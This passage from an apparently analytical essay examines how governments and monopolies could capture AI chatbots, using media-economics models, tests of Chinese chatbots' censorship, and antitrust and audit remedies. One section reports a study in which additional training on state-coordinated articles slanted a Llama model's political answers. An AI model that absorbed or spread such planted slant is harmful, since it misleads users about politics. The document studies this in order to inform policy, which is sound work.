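Peru's government took this threat seriously under President Alberto Fujimori. His head of intelligence kept detailed records of the bribes he paid, and the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians did. The evidence from other countries is weaker. Across 88 countries, leaders had been in office for an average of 10.8 years where the five largest newspapers had more than three-quarters of the market, and 5.3 years elsewhere. Besley and Prat warn that this is only a correlation. A long-serving leader may have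 closed the other newspapers.

*N* falls to one if a single chatbot dominates, or if many chatbots use the same language model and the government can influence its developer. In the second case, a chatbot that searches the web might still find the story. In the formal model, all voters learn of a scandal as soon as one outlet publishes it. In practice, while newspapers still report independently, a government that controlled the only chatbot would keep a story only from people who used no other news source. That group would be small today, because few people rely mainly on AI for news.

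Ownership changes *τ*, the difficulty of influencing an outlet. Besley and Prat expect state-owned media to be the easiest to influence, and private companies with many small shareholders to be the hardest. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward. For example, two of Italy's three largest national newspapers belonged to the group that makes Fiat cars, which stood to gain from limits on Asian imports. Google and Microsoft also sell many products besides chatbots, so a government could do them favours that people would be unlikely to connect with a chatbot's answers.

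### Chinese chatbots and the limits of the model

In August 2026, NewsGuard published a test that seems to show capture. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven leading Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. But NewsGuard counts refusals as failures and found that they explained most of the gap, so the result does not mean that the Chinese chatbots stated falsehoods twice as often. Refusing to answer is a form of silence, which is also what the politician buys in Besley and Prat's model.

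The model would not have predicted that seven competing chatbots would all fall silent, because buying seven companies is expensive. China's government doesn't have to buy them, because its regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, as *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains. Zhang quotes a rule that AI services must uphold "core socialist values". Ordering seven companies to comply takes little more effort than ordering one, so competition protects users much less from a government that can demand silence than from one that has to pay for it.

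The same test applies when many chatbots run on one model. Lin and Blachez cite reports that businesses outside China are adopting Chinese models because they cost less. Someone who uses a shop's or a bank's chatbot may then get answers shaped by Chinese censorship without knowing which model produced them. How often this happens depends on where the refusals come from. Refusals trained into the model will probably remain when it is used abroad, but a foreign company that runs only the model will avoid refusals produced by a separate filter in the Chinese product.

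### Influence without capturing anyone

A government can also affect chatbots it has no dealings with, through the text developers train them on. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies to show this, with China as the main case.

A search of a large public collection of training text found that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents contained phrases from media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate was as high as 24%. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from these media 3% to 10% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned from them.

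Waight and colleagues then tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving one of Meta's Llama models additional training on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. They also asked commercial chatbots the same questions about China in two languages. Nine people who did not know which answer was which judged the Chinese-language one more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the media were less free.

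The comparison between countries shows only a correlation, and the researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that no single study of theirs could prove the claim. The training experiment is the strongest evidence of cause, but it used an older model and a high concentration of state media. An answer can also be favourable without being false.

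Web search adds to the effect. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) found that when people in 16 countries asked AI systems questions in the national language, 16.7% of the citations to the country's own outlets went to state-controlled media, compared with 6.0% for questions in English. The systems cited state outlets about as often as the outlets' share of web traffic would suggest, but cited comparable commercial outlets at only 0.61 times their share. One possible explanation is that commercial publishers block AI companies more often.

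In smaller languages, a government may supply a large part of the text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which collected 118 million state media articles, found that such articles made up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur web text available for training.

More chatbots do not make this kind of influence more expensive, because the government pays for its newspapers and websites once, and every chatbot trained on the text may pick up the same slant. More independent Uyghur-language publishers would help, because their articles would dilute the official ones. Competition among publishers therefore does more to protect a Uyghur speaker from state propaganda than competition among chatbots does.

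### The case for a dominant company

Despite these dangers, a single chatbot company might have better reasons to be accurate than any of five competitors.

If there were only one chatbot company, everyone would know who had made an error. The freelance writer who could not remember whether he had used ChatGPT or Claude would have known which company to complain to. When people say only that "an AI" got something wrong, all chatbot companies lose some trust. One of five equal companies bears a fifth of that loss, even if the error was its own, whereas a monopolist bears all of it.

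A monopolist can also spread the cost of checking over more users. Suppose a system that catches invented sources costs $30 million a year, however many people use the chatbot. A company with 20 million users, each worth $10 a year in profit, will buy the system only if it would otherwise lose at least 3 million of them, or 15%. A monopolist with 100 million users, each worth the same $10, would buy it to avoid losing 3%. If the lack of competition lets it earn $20 from each user, it would buy the system to avoid losing 1.5%. Five competitors would each have to pay for their own system.

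A monopolist could test a new model for another month without losing customers to a company that released one sooner. It could also let its chatbot admit ignorance or disagree with users, since they couldn't leave for a more flattering product. Gentzkow and Shapiro mention that some people consider the BBC especially informative because it does not depend on winning customers in the usual way. But unlike the BBC, which has a public duty to inform, a chatbot company that makes money from subscriptions or advertising still gains by keeping people in conversation.

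The arithmetic also depends on how many users would leave. In the example, the monopolist needs to fear losing 1.5% of its users and the smaller company 15%. The monopolist has the stronger incentive unless people are more than ten times as likely to leave a company that has rivals. They may well be, because opening Gemini instead of ChatGPT takes a few seconds, while giving up chatbots altogether means going back to slower ways of finding things out. A monopolist might correctly expect to lose almost no users after a scandal.

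### What users lose with the last rival

A monopolist can also be careless because no competitor shows users what its answers leave out. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, an outlet without rivals to reveal its errors keeps telling people what they already believe, unless the truth often comes out anyway.

Users would also lose the ability to compare answers. When one chatbot declines a question and another answers it correctly, a user can see that the first could have done better. With only one chatbot, the user cannot tell whether the question is hard or the product is poor. Similarly, when a sole newspaper carried no important story, its readers could not tell whether nothing important had happened or the paper had missed it.

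An owner with political aims gains the most from having no rivals. The survey by Gentzkow and colleagues includes a simple model of this. Suppose the owner of a town's only newspaper supports the mayor and hides six of every ten scandals. Readers know roughly how much the paper hides, and some stop buying it. The owner accepts that loss but would not hide everything, because the paper would then have no readers to influence.

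Suppose a second owner, who also supports the mayor, starts a paper. The new paper can take nearly all the readers by hiding five scandals in ten instead of six, and it still protects the mayor almost as well. The first paper then hides four, and both papers keep hiding less until neither hides anything. In this model, competition removes the slant even though both owners want it.

The result depends on readers knowing how much each newspaper hides. Chatbot users rarely know this about chatbots, so a second chatbot would do less to discipline a political owner than the model predicts. Gentzkow and colleagues also describe a version of the model in which an owner can confuse readers about a rival's reports as well as slant its own. In that version, two outlets on each side are enough to discipline owners, but two in total are not.

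Zhang would reply that a dominant chatbot still faces competition from search engines and the press. The objection is fair if those sources are independent of the chatbot, but Google runs both a leading chatbot and the leading search engine. Stucke (2026) argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* that Google's position in search could also make rival chatbots depend on it, because a model needs search results to answer questions about recent events.

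Stucke illustrates this with two chatbots' answers to a question about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, asked several days after his death. Gemini, which could use Google's search engine, wrote eight paragraphs comparing the killing with the assassinations of the 1960s. Meta's chatbot, which apparently had no such access, wrote two sentences and suggested checking the news. The short answer was less useful, but it was not false, and it sent the user to better sources.

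Google receives nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and Microsoft would need 17.5 years to collect the search and click data that Google collects in 13 months. Stucke concludes that rivals must use Google's results or fall behind. That may be too strong, since rival AI search services differ a good deal in the websites they cite most often.

### Antitrust remedies

The third condition for market discipline is that a company loses customers when it makes errors. Antitrust law can restore this condition by making sure customers have competitors to switch to. If those competitors are independent, antitrust law also helps people notice errors.

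American courts applied antitrust law to the supply of news in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press, a news agency owned by its member newspapers, had rules that let members block local competitors from joining. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency and said the public's welfare depended on "the widest possible dissemination of information from diverse and antagonistic sources".

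The remedy served only part of that aim. It let more newspapers print Associated Press dispatches, so more papers could survive and readers had more choice. But it did not add a second reporter at any event. If the agency made a mistake, more papers could now repeat it.

In September 2025, in the case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and banned exclusive deals for its search engine and Gemini, but still let it pay to be the default. Stucke thinks the order is too weak, and notes that Mehta held back partly because he expected AI to weaken Google's hold on search. Data sharing could help a new chatbot compete. But if every chatbot relied on Google's data to find its sources, users would gain less from comparing answers, even if they could switch more easily.

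Regulators in Europe have begun to look at AI answers too. In October 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special legal status in search, covering AI Overviews, that lets the authority set rules for the company. Two months later the European Commission opened an investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. Fairer terms for publishers would support the newspapers and fact-checkers that notice chatbots' errors, even if no user switched chatbots.

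More competition may not be enough to discourage falsehoods. Stucke argues that companies paid by advertisers compete for people's attention, and that true content does not always attract the most. He wants American states to pass laws that Congress considered but did not adopt. Congress once tried to keep rival newsrooms open by reducing competition. A 1970 law let two papers in the same city set their prices together as long as their newsrooms stayed separate. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, this gave both papers profits they could lose if they misled readers, while each could still expose the other's errors. It also raised prices for readers and advertisers.

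None of this helps much if all the competing chatbots run on one model. Breaking up the largest chatbot company, for example, would create several brands with the same faults unless the new companies trained their own models. Companies that rent a model can test others before choosing one, so they could discipline its developer by switching, as editors could by changing news agencies. But the businesses now choosing Chinese models seem to care mostly about price.

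### Transparency, traceability and audits

Zhang prefers rules that give people better information. *Transparency* duties, such as publishing a model's known weaknesses, would help users notice errors. *Traceability*, which lets people find out where a text came from, would help them blame the right producer. Traceability matters most when many chatbots share a model. A chatbot could name its model, as newspapers often named the agency that had supplied a story. A user who saw that two chatbots ran on the same model would know not to treat their agreement as confirmation.

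Outside audits also help people notice errors, and can replace some of the scrutiny that a rival used to supply. In 1947, the Hutchins Commission proposed an independent agency that would report every year on the performance of the press and investigate its lies. Private gifts would pay for the agency, which would have a ten-year trial. An auditor's independence would matter even more with one dominant chatbot, because a government that controlled both the chatbot and its auditor could hide an error completely.

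If a company has no rival, an auditor can also compare its current model with last year's by asking both the same questions. This would show whether the company was improving, but not how good a competitor might have been. Giving the company a list of its errors also makes repairs a little cheaper, because the company no longer has to pay to find them.

But if customers have no alternative, a bad audit does little more than embarrass a monopolist. The transparency, traceability and audits that Zhang proposes all work by informing people's choices, so they need antitrust law to ensure that people have a choice. Zhang would also let courts apply the Hand formula for negligence to chatbot companies, after confirming that someone had suffered real harm. This would replace market discipline with legal liability, which could make leaving an error more expensive than fixing it, even for a company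 whose customers cannot go elsewhere.
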